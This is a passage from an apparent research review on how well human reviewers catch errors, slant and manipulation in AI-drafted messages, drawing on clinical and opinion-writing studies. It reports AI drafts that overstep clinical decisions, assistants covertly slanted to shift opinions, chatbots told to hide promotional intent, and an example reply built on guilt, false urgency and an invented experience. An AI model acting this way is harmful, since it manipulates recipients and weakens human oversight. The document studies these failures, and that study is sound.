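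These rates describe drafts from 2023 and 2024, and newer models seem to write better ones. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from a hospital-managed system averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer drafts less. This is a reason to expect higher use today, but the study didn't measure use, since the clinicians didn't edit any drafts and the researchers selected the messages.

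### What did the Dartmouth study measure?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) estimated how much clinicians would have to change a draft, without asking anyone to edit one. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians from January 2020 to September 2024. They used about 144,000 of these to train models and built three test sets, totaling 700 messages, from the rest. The hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages, although Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, refers to drafts by "the portal's AI", which could suggest that patients' doctors were already using the tool.

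Their tool treats a clinician's own reply as the target. It splits that reply into sentences and uses a language model to look for matching content in the draft. Matching content (*M*) can stay. Content that appears only in the clinician's reply needs adding (*A*), and content that appears only in the draft needs deleting (*D*). The tool then calculates:

precision = *M* / (*M* + *D*)

recall = *M* / (*M* + *A*)

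score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A draft that completely matches the clinician's reply scores 1, and one with nothing in common scores 0. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing the draft would save, assuming that additions and deletions take equal effort. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what a good reply covers, scored 0.26. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so to turn the draft into their own reply, a clinician would have to delete about 80% of it and add 57% of what they wanted to say.

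The score was only 0.24 even when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Competent people evidently answer the same message in very different ways, so a large predicted edit is weak evidence that a draft was wrong.

Three small models, given only basic instructions, gave answers where a clinician would often have asked for more information first. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while the models asked about them in 2% and 5% of drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for the clinicians. Further training on the themes of good replies raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, so developers can reduce this fault.

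Dartmouth gives an example of how this could matter. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

A separate content analysis, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, found similar gaps in AI replies to primary care messages. Information gathering was weak in 37% of the 139 replies to general messages. Dartmouth researchers also mention irrelevant and inaccurate medical details, but their tool estimates editing, so it doesn't count the drafts that would have harmed someone.

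### Why can editing take longer than writing?

Editing a draft means reading it, comparing it with the patient's message, deciding which sentences to keep and writing whatever is missing. If the right reply is two lines long, writing it from scratch may be quicker. Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, told the university that changing 75% of a message may take a physician more time and energy than starting over. He guessed that the share would need to fall below 30% for a substantial benefit. These thresholds are one experienced doctor's opinion, because the researchers have not yet timed clinicians at work.

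The Groningen records do include times, and they partly support him.

| How the clinician replied | Median time before starting | Median writing time | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a tenth or more of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started blank | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft but kept less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

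Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster but took longer to begin, which cancelled out most of the time saved. Those who opened the draft and then replaced nearly all of it were the slowest, but the differences in total time were small and could be due to chance. The slowest group may also have been answering harder messages.

Later reports of time savings have the same problem. In New York, replies that used a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for those written from scratch, but NYU Tandon notes that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study in which AI-drafted replies were faster, but adopting the tool was associated with slower turnaround and clinicians' after-hours work did not fall. This may be because people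 use drafts for easy messages and lose time reading the ones they reject.

Much of the editing may also have little to do with safety. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that edits to clinical interpretations took physicians the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

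### Could a draft make an angry patient angrier?

In *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (2024), Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 50 messages with a negative tone that patients had sent in 2020, and compared its replies with what the clinic had done at the time. Nobody reviewed or sent the drafts, so the results show the kind of problem a reviewer might face, but not how often reviewers would fix it. The model is also long out of date.

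One patient wrote angrily that a doctor had refused to refill a prescription for bupropion, an antidepressant. The patient threatened to complain to the medical authorities. The model's first draft explained how to contact the state medical board. After the researchers told the model to answer as the patient's physician, it apologised but still encouraged the patient to file a complaint. The clinic's records contain no written reply, but staff opened a refill request the same day.

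Baxter and colleagues regarded the advice to complain as a risk of escalation. The advice sounds strange coming from a physician and does not address the missing medicine. But patients have a legitimate interest in knowing how to complain, and a reviewer who deleted the advice might be protecting the clinic more than the patient. Whether deleting it reduces harm depends on what the reviewer writes instead.

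Another patient demanded Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, and complained about poor communication. The staff member who answered the real message apologised and passed the request to a doctor. With the added instruction, the model replied as the physician and agreed to prescribe the drug, a clinical decision that nobody had made. The draft was conciliatory, so a reviewer who checked only for politeness would have missed the main problem.

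Sometimes the best response was an appointment in person, which the team arranged when a patient sent a message that was pure abuse. A usage log would probably count a draft reply to that message as unused, just as it would a draft that a clinician had found dangerous or hadn't read.

### Do clinicians edit visit notes more or less?

Physicians appear to keep much more of an AI draft when it is a visit note. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the medical record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 individual notes. In those, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

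The difference from patient messages is probably because a visit note mainly records a conversation the physician has just had, while writing a reply requires deciding what the patient should do next. Discarding a long note also means more rewriting than discarding a short message. However, individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

In the pilot, the amount of editing was also a poor guide to error. Physicians rated 356 of the draft notes for mistakes, and ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 they rated. Yet physicians changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes from that specialty with editing figures. The median for family doctors was only 8.3%, although some of the drafts they rated had serious faults. Three ear, nose and throat specialists are too few to represent their field, but they evidently rewrote drafts for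 reasons other than safety.

Across all specialties, 19 of the 356 rated notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the unedited notes had serious errors at the same rate, about eight of the 143 would have entered the record with a serious error. The real number could be lower, because physicians had good reason to leave the best drafts alone, or higher, because the ratings include only errors that physicians noticed. Taylor and colleagues did not report whether any of the serious errors were in unedited notes.

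When physicians do edit notes, they mostly change facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits in 200 notes at UC Irvine. About 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, and some edits fit several categories. Only 3.1% changed the warmth or politeness of the text. That share may be higher for messages, where tone matters more because the patient is the intended reader.

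### How much do health workers say they check?

Hospital logs don't record people who draft text with a chatbot in their browser. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly, most often ChatGPT. Nearly four in five of these users used AI to draft referral or discharge letters, a task fairly close to pre-send review.

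The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. They may have skimmed the rest or accepted it unread. The true figure is probably lower than 70.3%, because people tend to overstate how carefully they do their jobs, and the survey had no logs to compare with their answers.

Almost two thirds (64.3%) had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. They therefore had reason to check, but those who trusted AI text more tended to check less of it. The correlation was modest (−0.31). People may check less because they trust the tool, or they may trust it more because they check less and so find fewer errors.

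### What can an edit log show?

An edit log can show how often people use drafts, how much text they change and which passages they remove, but not how many harmful drafts they catch.

Discarding a draft keeps its errors from reaching the patient, even if the clinician never noticed them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them harmful, and clinicians use 20% of the drafts without regard to quality. About 20 harmful drafts will reach the editing stage. If smoother writing raises use to 60% and the share of harmful drafts stays the same, about 60 will, even though clinicians are just as careful as before. Low use may therefore have protected patients in the early deployments, and that protection will shrink as drafts become more appealing. The clinicians' own replies to the other messages can also contain errors, which won't appear in a log of AI drafts.

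The size of an edit is no better a guide, as the norovirus reply from Groningen showed. In an example from UC Irvine, the draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, which made no sense, and a two-word change corrected it to 500 mg. Larger edits can still miss the error that matters. In Biro's simulation, physicians revised a flawed draft but left its error in place.

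Unedited drafts are the hardest to interpret, because the draft may have needed no changes or the reviewer may not have read it. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a possible sign that reviewers' vigilance is changing. A sudden rise would be worth investigating, but it could also result from an upgrade to a better model.

To calculate from its logs how often staff catch harmful or manipulative drafts, a hospital would need independent experts to judge a sample of the original drafts, including discarded and unedited ones. The experts could check for manipulation as well as clinical errors. The existing logs give little reason to think that staff catch manipulation, because NYU Tandon reports that staff were more likely to use drafts that sounded human and empathetic, and a manipulative message can easily sound that way.

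Even a complete log would miss some anchoring, because a clinician may read the draft, adopt its plan, and then start with a blank reply. The log would count that draft as discarded.

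## Does seeing the draft change what the reviewer would have said?

An edit log starts when the draft appears, so it can't show what the clinician would have written without it. Experiments can, by comparing people who work from drafts or suggestions with people who write without them. The main experiment on patient messages is about clinical content. The others are about opinions and personal style, and most test slant, a consistent lean towards one side of a question. An honest writer can argue for one side, but choosing only the convenient arguments can also manipulate people without telling them anything false.

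### How can a sound draft lead to a worse reply?

Even a careful reviewer can be anchored by a draft. A worked example given to the oncologists in the experiment reported in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) shows how this might happen. A 55-year-old man is two weeks into chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer. He has been unusually tired for a week, is struggling with daily tasks and asks whether he should be concerned. The sample reply written from scratch first asks whether he has other symptoms and which tasks are giving him trouble, then reassures him. GPT-4's draft contains no questions. It explains that fatigue is common, offers five tips on topics such as naps, walking and diet, and advises him to contact his care team if things get worse.

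An oncologist who edits this draft starts from the topics it covers. All five tips are reasonable, so there is little to correct. The draft's length makes it look complete, and its calm tone makes the situation seem less urgent. The oncologist may shorten a tip or make the greeting warmer and still never ask about other symptoms. An oncologist writing from scratch has to decide what the patient needs to hear, but one editing a draft can skip that step and only check for errors, which is easier.

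### What did the oncologists write?

Chen and colleagues invented 100 cancer patients, each with a short medical history and a message. GPT-4 helped write the cases, and an oncologist revised them. Six other oncologists each answered 26 messages alone. They then received 26 different messages with GPT-4 drafts to edit, but the researchers didn't tell them who or what had written the drafts. Each stage included all 100 patients, and two oncologists answered 56 of them, so the two sets of replies answered the same messages.

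| | Written alone | GPT-4 draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 34 | 169 | 160 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 67 | 45 | 46 |

On average, editing shortened the drafts by only nine words. The edited replies were nearly five times as long as those the same six people had written alone, and about as hard to read as the drafts.

Some of this probably has little to do with anchoring. The instructions told the oncologists to modify the draft, whereas the San Diego physicians could click a button to start a blank reply. Busy people also write short messages because typing takes time, and they have no reason to delete paragraphs of sound advice to get back to 34 words.

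The differences in content are harder to explain as saved effort. Chen and colleagues labelled the replies for ten kinds of content, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. Overall, the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts, but both differed from the replies oncologists wrote without a draft. Oncologists writing without a draft more often told patients about a clinical action they would take, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. Their edited replies contained more advice on managing at home and on what to do if symptoms got worse. A promise to order a scan takes only a few words, so an oncologist who thought of it while editing could easily have added it.

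Edited replies may also have been less likely to tell patients to seek urgent care. Because 56 patients had two replies of each kind, the researchers ran the comparison twice with different replies, and this difference was statistically significant only once. Such a change would be especially dangerous because, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the research, when a draft could have harmed a patient, it was usually because it failed to tell them to get immediate care.

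The oncologists' edits improved the drafts. They tended to delete passive phrases such as "it is important" and add more direct ones such as "to come in". But their edited replies still contained less direct action than the replies they wrote from scratch. This is typical of anchoring, in which people move away from a starting point but stop too soon.

The study's best evidence in favour of review is that the oncologists also made larger edits to drafts they rated as more harmful or less acceptable, as measured by edit distance. They rated each draft just after editing it. They considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes, but thought that 11 of the 156 (7.1%) could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one more could cause a death.

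However, the same oncologists rated and edited the drafts. An oncologist who overlooked the danger in a draft would give it a low harm rating and edit it lightly, and the correlation would look just as strong. Chen and colleagues also had no one rate the edited replies for harm. The study therefore can't show whether the 12 worst drafts became safe, and it gives no catch rate like the one from Biro's planted errors.

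Working from the same draft made the oncologists' replies more alike. Agreement between two oncologists answering the same patient averaged 0.10 when they wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited the draft, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that this consistency could improve care. But agreement was highest (0.90) on whether to include extensive education, which the drafts supplied. Agreement on whether the patient needed urgent care fell from 0.41 to 0.24, though with only 56 patients that drop could be chance. A hospital that has two clinicians approve the same draft should not count their agreement as two independent opinions.

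The study is small, and all six oncologists wrote replies without drafts first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second stage. It is also unclear whether the drafts changed how serious the cases seemed, because the preprint's text and one of its tables contradict each other on whether the oncologists perceived more severe medical events with drafts or without them. The study does show fairly clearly that the edited replies resembled the drafts far more than they resembled the replies these doctors wrote on their own.

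### From "what do I think?" to "do I agree?"

The oncologists' replies show the result of anchoring but not what the doctors were thinking. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested how to continue. Immediately afterwards, the researchers replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking.

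The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out the next point. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant recalled. Many accepted a suggestion because they agreed with it, or because it didn't contradict what they were going to say. They changed the wording or added a personal experience, but usually kept the idea. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wanted to argue back, so even the suggestions they rejected influenced what they wrote about.

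Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete or change anything, but they could only judge the ideas the assistant showed them. Reviewers of a finished draft are in a similar position, and being able to edit every word may falsely reassure them too.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions from an assistant critical of social media, and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with about four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the text people typed themselves. These odds probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued whatever the person had already started to write. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the researchers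 assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

A complete draft could influence a reviewer more than a stream of short suggestions would, because it usually arrives before the reviewer has written anything, while short suggestions appear after the person has begun to write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions had more effect on the opinions people expressed.

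### Can a writing assistant change what people believe?

The sessions came from an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people, who had not taken part in the writing, judged the opinion in each sentence.

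Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The average difference in expressed opinion was half a standard deviation.

People's own views also shifted, but less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual standards, and most people would presumably have given the same answer without the assistant.

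Only 10% of participants thought the slanted assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted them. Even when it contradicted them, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. People therefore seem less likely to notice slant when they agree with it, which is a problem for pre-send review because organisations often have drafts checked by people who share the sender's outlook.

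Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so Jakesch and colleagues considered whether they had accepted text just to finish quickly. Haste explains part of the result, since the assistant had the most effect on the posts of people who spent less than 160 seconds writing. However, it still clearly affected the posts of those who took four to six minutes (0.34 standard deviations), and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

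A later pair of experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, extended the idea to more contentious questions. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers were motivated partly by the fact that email, document and social media programs already offer such suggestions. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. If someone began "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

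Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants who saw biased suggestions from an AI assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted none of the suggested text, so an edit log would show no trace of AI in their essays even though the suggestions had apparently changed their minds. About three quarters of participants with the assistant described its suggestions as reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots did not prevent the shift.

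Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both sets of experiments, and Jakesch is a co-author of *Reactive Writers*. No unconnected team appears to have published an attempt to repeat the original experiment. The nearest independent evidence concerns chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. Early in the study, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot presented social media positively to some participants and weighed the pros and cons for others. The two groups' attitudes then differed by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effect Jakesch and colleagues had found on the same subject. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

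The main experiment had a much weaker result. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). One likely reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added prompts to encourage economic conversations, 40% of the participants with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

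This is reassuring about assistants that insert an unrelated opinion, but less so about drafts, which by design cover the same subject as the message. If a company's model tends to give a particular answer to complaints, everyone who reviews its replies will keep seeing that answer. But nobody in these experiments reviewed drafts for weeks, so it's unclear whether the effect would build up or people would learn to discount the slant.

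### What if the suggestions were simply good arguments?

An innocent explanation for all of this is that the assistant may have given people good reasons to change their minds. One of Bhat's participants had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without help. Most people would call both cases learning. If a draft reminds an oncologist to explain a side effect and the oncologist does so, the patient may well be better off.

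Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments explain the whole effect. They reason that gradual persuasion would have grown stronger as people wrote, but the influence was about as strong in the first sentence as in the last. Most participants were also unaware that the assistant had influenced them. Neither point is decisive, because the first suggestions appeared within seconds, so participants could have read one good argument before finishing their first sentence, and people can forget where an idea came from. A better test would include a group that only read the same arguments, which this experiment did not have.

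But even if every argument was good, the objection doesn't show that review works. The researchers chose at random which side each assistant took, and people moved towards whichever side they got. Their final opinions therefore depended partly on that random choice, and not only on the balance of the evidence. There are sound arguments on both sides of the social media question, and an assistant can slant an essay by supplying only those for one side. Someone who checks each argument and finds it reasonable will approve the essay every time. To notice the slant, they would have to think of the missing arguments, which is hard for the same reason that it is hard to notice that the tired cancer patient needs to answer a question.

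The objection does limit the conclusion in another way, because a shift in opinion does not by itself prove harm, and none of these experiments measured whether people were left with false beliefs. They show that a reviewer may fail to notice slant, but whether the slant deceives the recipient depends on the message.

### Is the reviewer still an independent check?

Reviewers catch slant by comparing the draft with some standard, which for matters of opinion is usually their own view. Suppose a reviewer starts at 3 on a five-point scale and the draft takes a position of 5. If reading it moves the reviewer half a point, about as much as in the Williams-Ceci experiments, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. The reviewer has lost a quarter of the disagreement that would have prompted a correction, and probably doesn't know it. They will still notice blatant slant, but moderate slant may now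 seem like common sense to them.

Professionals may resist a draft's influence better than these participants did. The opinion experiments used paid volunteers, and Jakesch's asked about a subject that the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. A pharmacist who knows the maximum dose of a drug is unlikely to revise it because of a well-written draft. But many messages also involve less clear-cut judgements, such as whether a customer deserves a refund or how strongly to recommend a treatment, and a draft may sway the reviewer more easily on those.

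A large British study suggests that slant in an AI draft can survive review even when reviewers have already committed to a view. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people rate their agreement with political statements and write a paragraph on each. One of three AI models then drafted another paragraph from either the person's rating, some bullet points or the full text. The researchers told participants to edit the draft until it reflected their own opinion.

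The writers edited only 23% of the drafts, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. But to readers who didn't know where the paragraphs came from, the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8) than their own paragraphs did. The writers had said they would mostly dislike seeming more extreme.

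Some of this difference may not be distortion, since a clearer paragraph might just convey a strong opinion that the writer had expressed badly. The shift in perceived extremity is also fairly small. But the writers let through a change they objected to in principle, even though they could compare the draft with their own version. Warnings didn't help here either. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those who had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme were no more likely to edit the draft. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing.

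Part of the problem may be that a draft starts to feel like one's own work after a few changes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people who wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some from scratch and some by editing drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini. Editing made the drafts sound more like the participants. But when the researchers measured style with software, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing, and to other participants' edited texts, than to what the same person had written unaided.

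The participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their personal style. Style matters much less than a missed emergency or a misleading argument, and software may detect differences that no reader would care about. But the participants were trying to replace the machine's style with their own, in kinds of writing where personal style mattered to them, and they still underestimated how much of the machine's style remained.

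## Can a reviewer recognise manipulation in a draft?

Even a reviewer who overlooks a draft's slant might notice a sentence that plays on the recipient's guilt or fear. Research on whether people notice such tactics is mainly about chatbots, websites and film scripts. The participants were either targets of the manipulation or annotators labelling transcripts, and none were checking a message to someone else.

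### An ordinary retention reply

In an invented example, a customer asks a fitness app to cancel a membership they hardly use. An AI model drafts a reply for Priya, a customer support worker, to check and send under her own name.

| Sentence in the draft | What it does |
|---|---|
| "You can cancel under Settings, and you'll keep access until 30 June." | Informs |
| "If cost is the problem, the basic plan is £6 a month instead of £14." | Informs, and gives a reason to stay |
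| "Your coach, Dana, put so much work into your plan and will be sad to see it go to waste." | Exploits guilt |
| "I can only hold the £6 price until midnight tonight." | Creates false urgency, since the price won't change |
| "I cancelled my own membership last year and regretted it within weeks." | Invents an experience |
| "We delete workout history after 90 days, so download anything you want to keep." | Informs |

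The reply is friendly and answers the request, so Priya could easily approve it. Two of the manipulative sentences are also false, so she might catch them as errors. She knows she never cancelled a membership, and she can look up the price. She can't judge the deadline by its wording, because the same sentence would be useful information if the offer did end at midnight.

The sentence about Dana is harder to recognise as manipulative because it may be true. Priya would have to notice that it makes the customer feel bad about leaving without giving them a reason to keep an app they don't use. Asking what each sentence gives the customer to consider is a sensible but imprecise test. "I'm sorry to see you go" also gives them nothing to consider, and few people would call it manipulative.

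### Why isn't checking the facts enough?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of harm. They say manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does, to their detriment. The sentence about Dana is therefore objectionable even if the customer cancels anyway. A reviewer who asks only whether a draft could hurt someone would probably let it through.

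Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, look for three signs of manipulation: a hidden aim, the exploitation of a weakness, and tailoring to the individual. The text of a draft may not reveal any of them. Priya might not know whether the company instructed the model, in its prompt, to do almost anything to keep customers, just as the clinicians in Groningen could not see their hospital's instructions. She also cannot tell whether this customer is unusually prone to guilt.

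Priya also lacks a cue that the customer might have, the feeling of being pushed, because the message isn't aimed at her. In interviews that Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) conducted for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one person who had chatted with a deliberately manipulative chatbot described a "feeling that it was trying to push me", without knowing how. But Priya's detachment could also help, since someone who doesn't feel guilty can read the sentence more calmly. Nobody appears to have compared how well targets and outside reviewers recognise manipulation in the same text.

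Strong emotion is not a reliable warning sign either. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 4,000 film dialogues for manipulation. The manipulative dialogues had much the same mix of emotions as the others, and joy and anger were the most common in both. A reviewer may see warmth and urgency in a customer-service draft as good writing.

Some manipulation is visible only across several messages. If Priya and four colleagues each approve one kind reminder to the same customer in a week, the customer receives a campaign of five messages, of which each reviewer has seen only one. An experiment on a different problem, unauthorised actions by AI agents, gives some idea of how much this can matter. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests. One request,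 to send a report to an approved auditor, looked harmless unless the reviewer knew that the agent had built the report from invoice data the user had said not to share.

Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those whose screen explained how the steps fitted together approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. A person who reviews one message in a series has about as little information as the first group.

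Even a reviewer who notices manipulation may not know what to do about it. Smith and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy for a false claim is correct information, but there is no established response to learning that an AI is manipulating you. Priya can delete the sentence about Dana, but if the whole reply is designed to delay the cancellation, she may have to write a new one.

### Do trained annotators agree on what is manipulative?

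To calculate a catch rate, someone has to decide which drafts are manipulative, and even trained people often disagree. Wang and colleagues had three students judge each of 4,000 film dialogues after attending tutorials and reading detailed instructions. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 dialogues (73%). Wang and colleagues call the judgement "very subjective". They had picked dialogues likely to contain manipulation, which may have made the task harder than sorting everyday messages.

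*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports lower agreement among five students who labelled conversations between several people. The students found manipulation through anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A polite business message is unlikely to contain much anger, so a reviewer may have to rely on the signs the students found harder to label.

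The study closest to drafting is *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), in which three researchers labelled manipulative behaviour in sessions of creative writing with an AI. They agreed fairly well on "tone policing", or objecting to how someone expresses a point (a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery (0.11). They often noticed agreeable behaviour but disagreed about how much was too much. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when almost every label is the same, so the real disagreement may be smaller. Even so, reviewers of friendly drafts also have to judge how much agreeableness is too much.

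Agreement can be much better when the definitions are narrow. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to use one of five tactics at fixed points in a conversation. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of its replies without knowing where the tactics were, using a codebook that defined each tactic. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78. The instructions probably produced unusually clear examples, such as the chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread in Paris.

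| Study | What people labelled | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Chatbot replies with scripted tactics | 2 researchers | 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Film dialogues | 3 students for each | 0.60 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Conversations between several people | 5 students | 0.43 |
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Creative writing sessions with an AI | 3 researchers | 0.39 on average |
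| Smith and colleagues | Chatbot replies | 2 researchers | 0.35 to 0.49 |

With agreement as low as in the last three studies, two panels could report quite different catch rates for the same drafts. But people can disagree about borderline cases and still recognise flagrant manipulation, so low agreement doesn't mean that manipulation is only a matter of opinion.

Language models still do not recognise manipulation reliably. Smith and colleagues recently tried to use one to label the replies in their study, but its labels hardly matched those of the two researchers (agreement of 0.01 to 0.11). Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4, now an old model, had flagged as manipulative, and judged only 464 (34%) to be so.

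### How often do people notice?

People recognise manipulation fairly well when asked to look for it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 young adults read pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and were asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. They recognised the manipulation in 82.9% of comparisons, although the paper also gives an average of about 7.5 out of 11 scenarios, or 68%. They tended to miss tactics that resembled ordinary help. Nearly everyone (31 of 34) objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with products to buy, but only 19 noticed needless padding and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

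Recognition is much rarer when people are busy with another task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that was set to use a manipulative tactic ten times in all. Participants could flag any reply, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time. When the chatbot invented an experience, they flagged it 14% of the time and followed the suggestion 73% of the time. Some people may have noticed a tactic without flagging it. Participants may also have followed many of the suggestions because they liked them, and the study had no comparison group with an honest chatbot.

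A larger experiment shows more clearly that people can miss manipulation that changes their choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 readers choose a book to keep. Of those who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote these books. Only 22.3% of that chatbot group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% said they had noticed any bias.

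Most people who noticed the bias could name a sponsored book, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. That may be even harder for a reviewer, because each recommendation can be reasonable on its own. The bias shows only in which books the chatbot leaves out, and someone approving a single reply can't see that.

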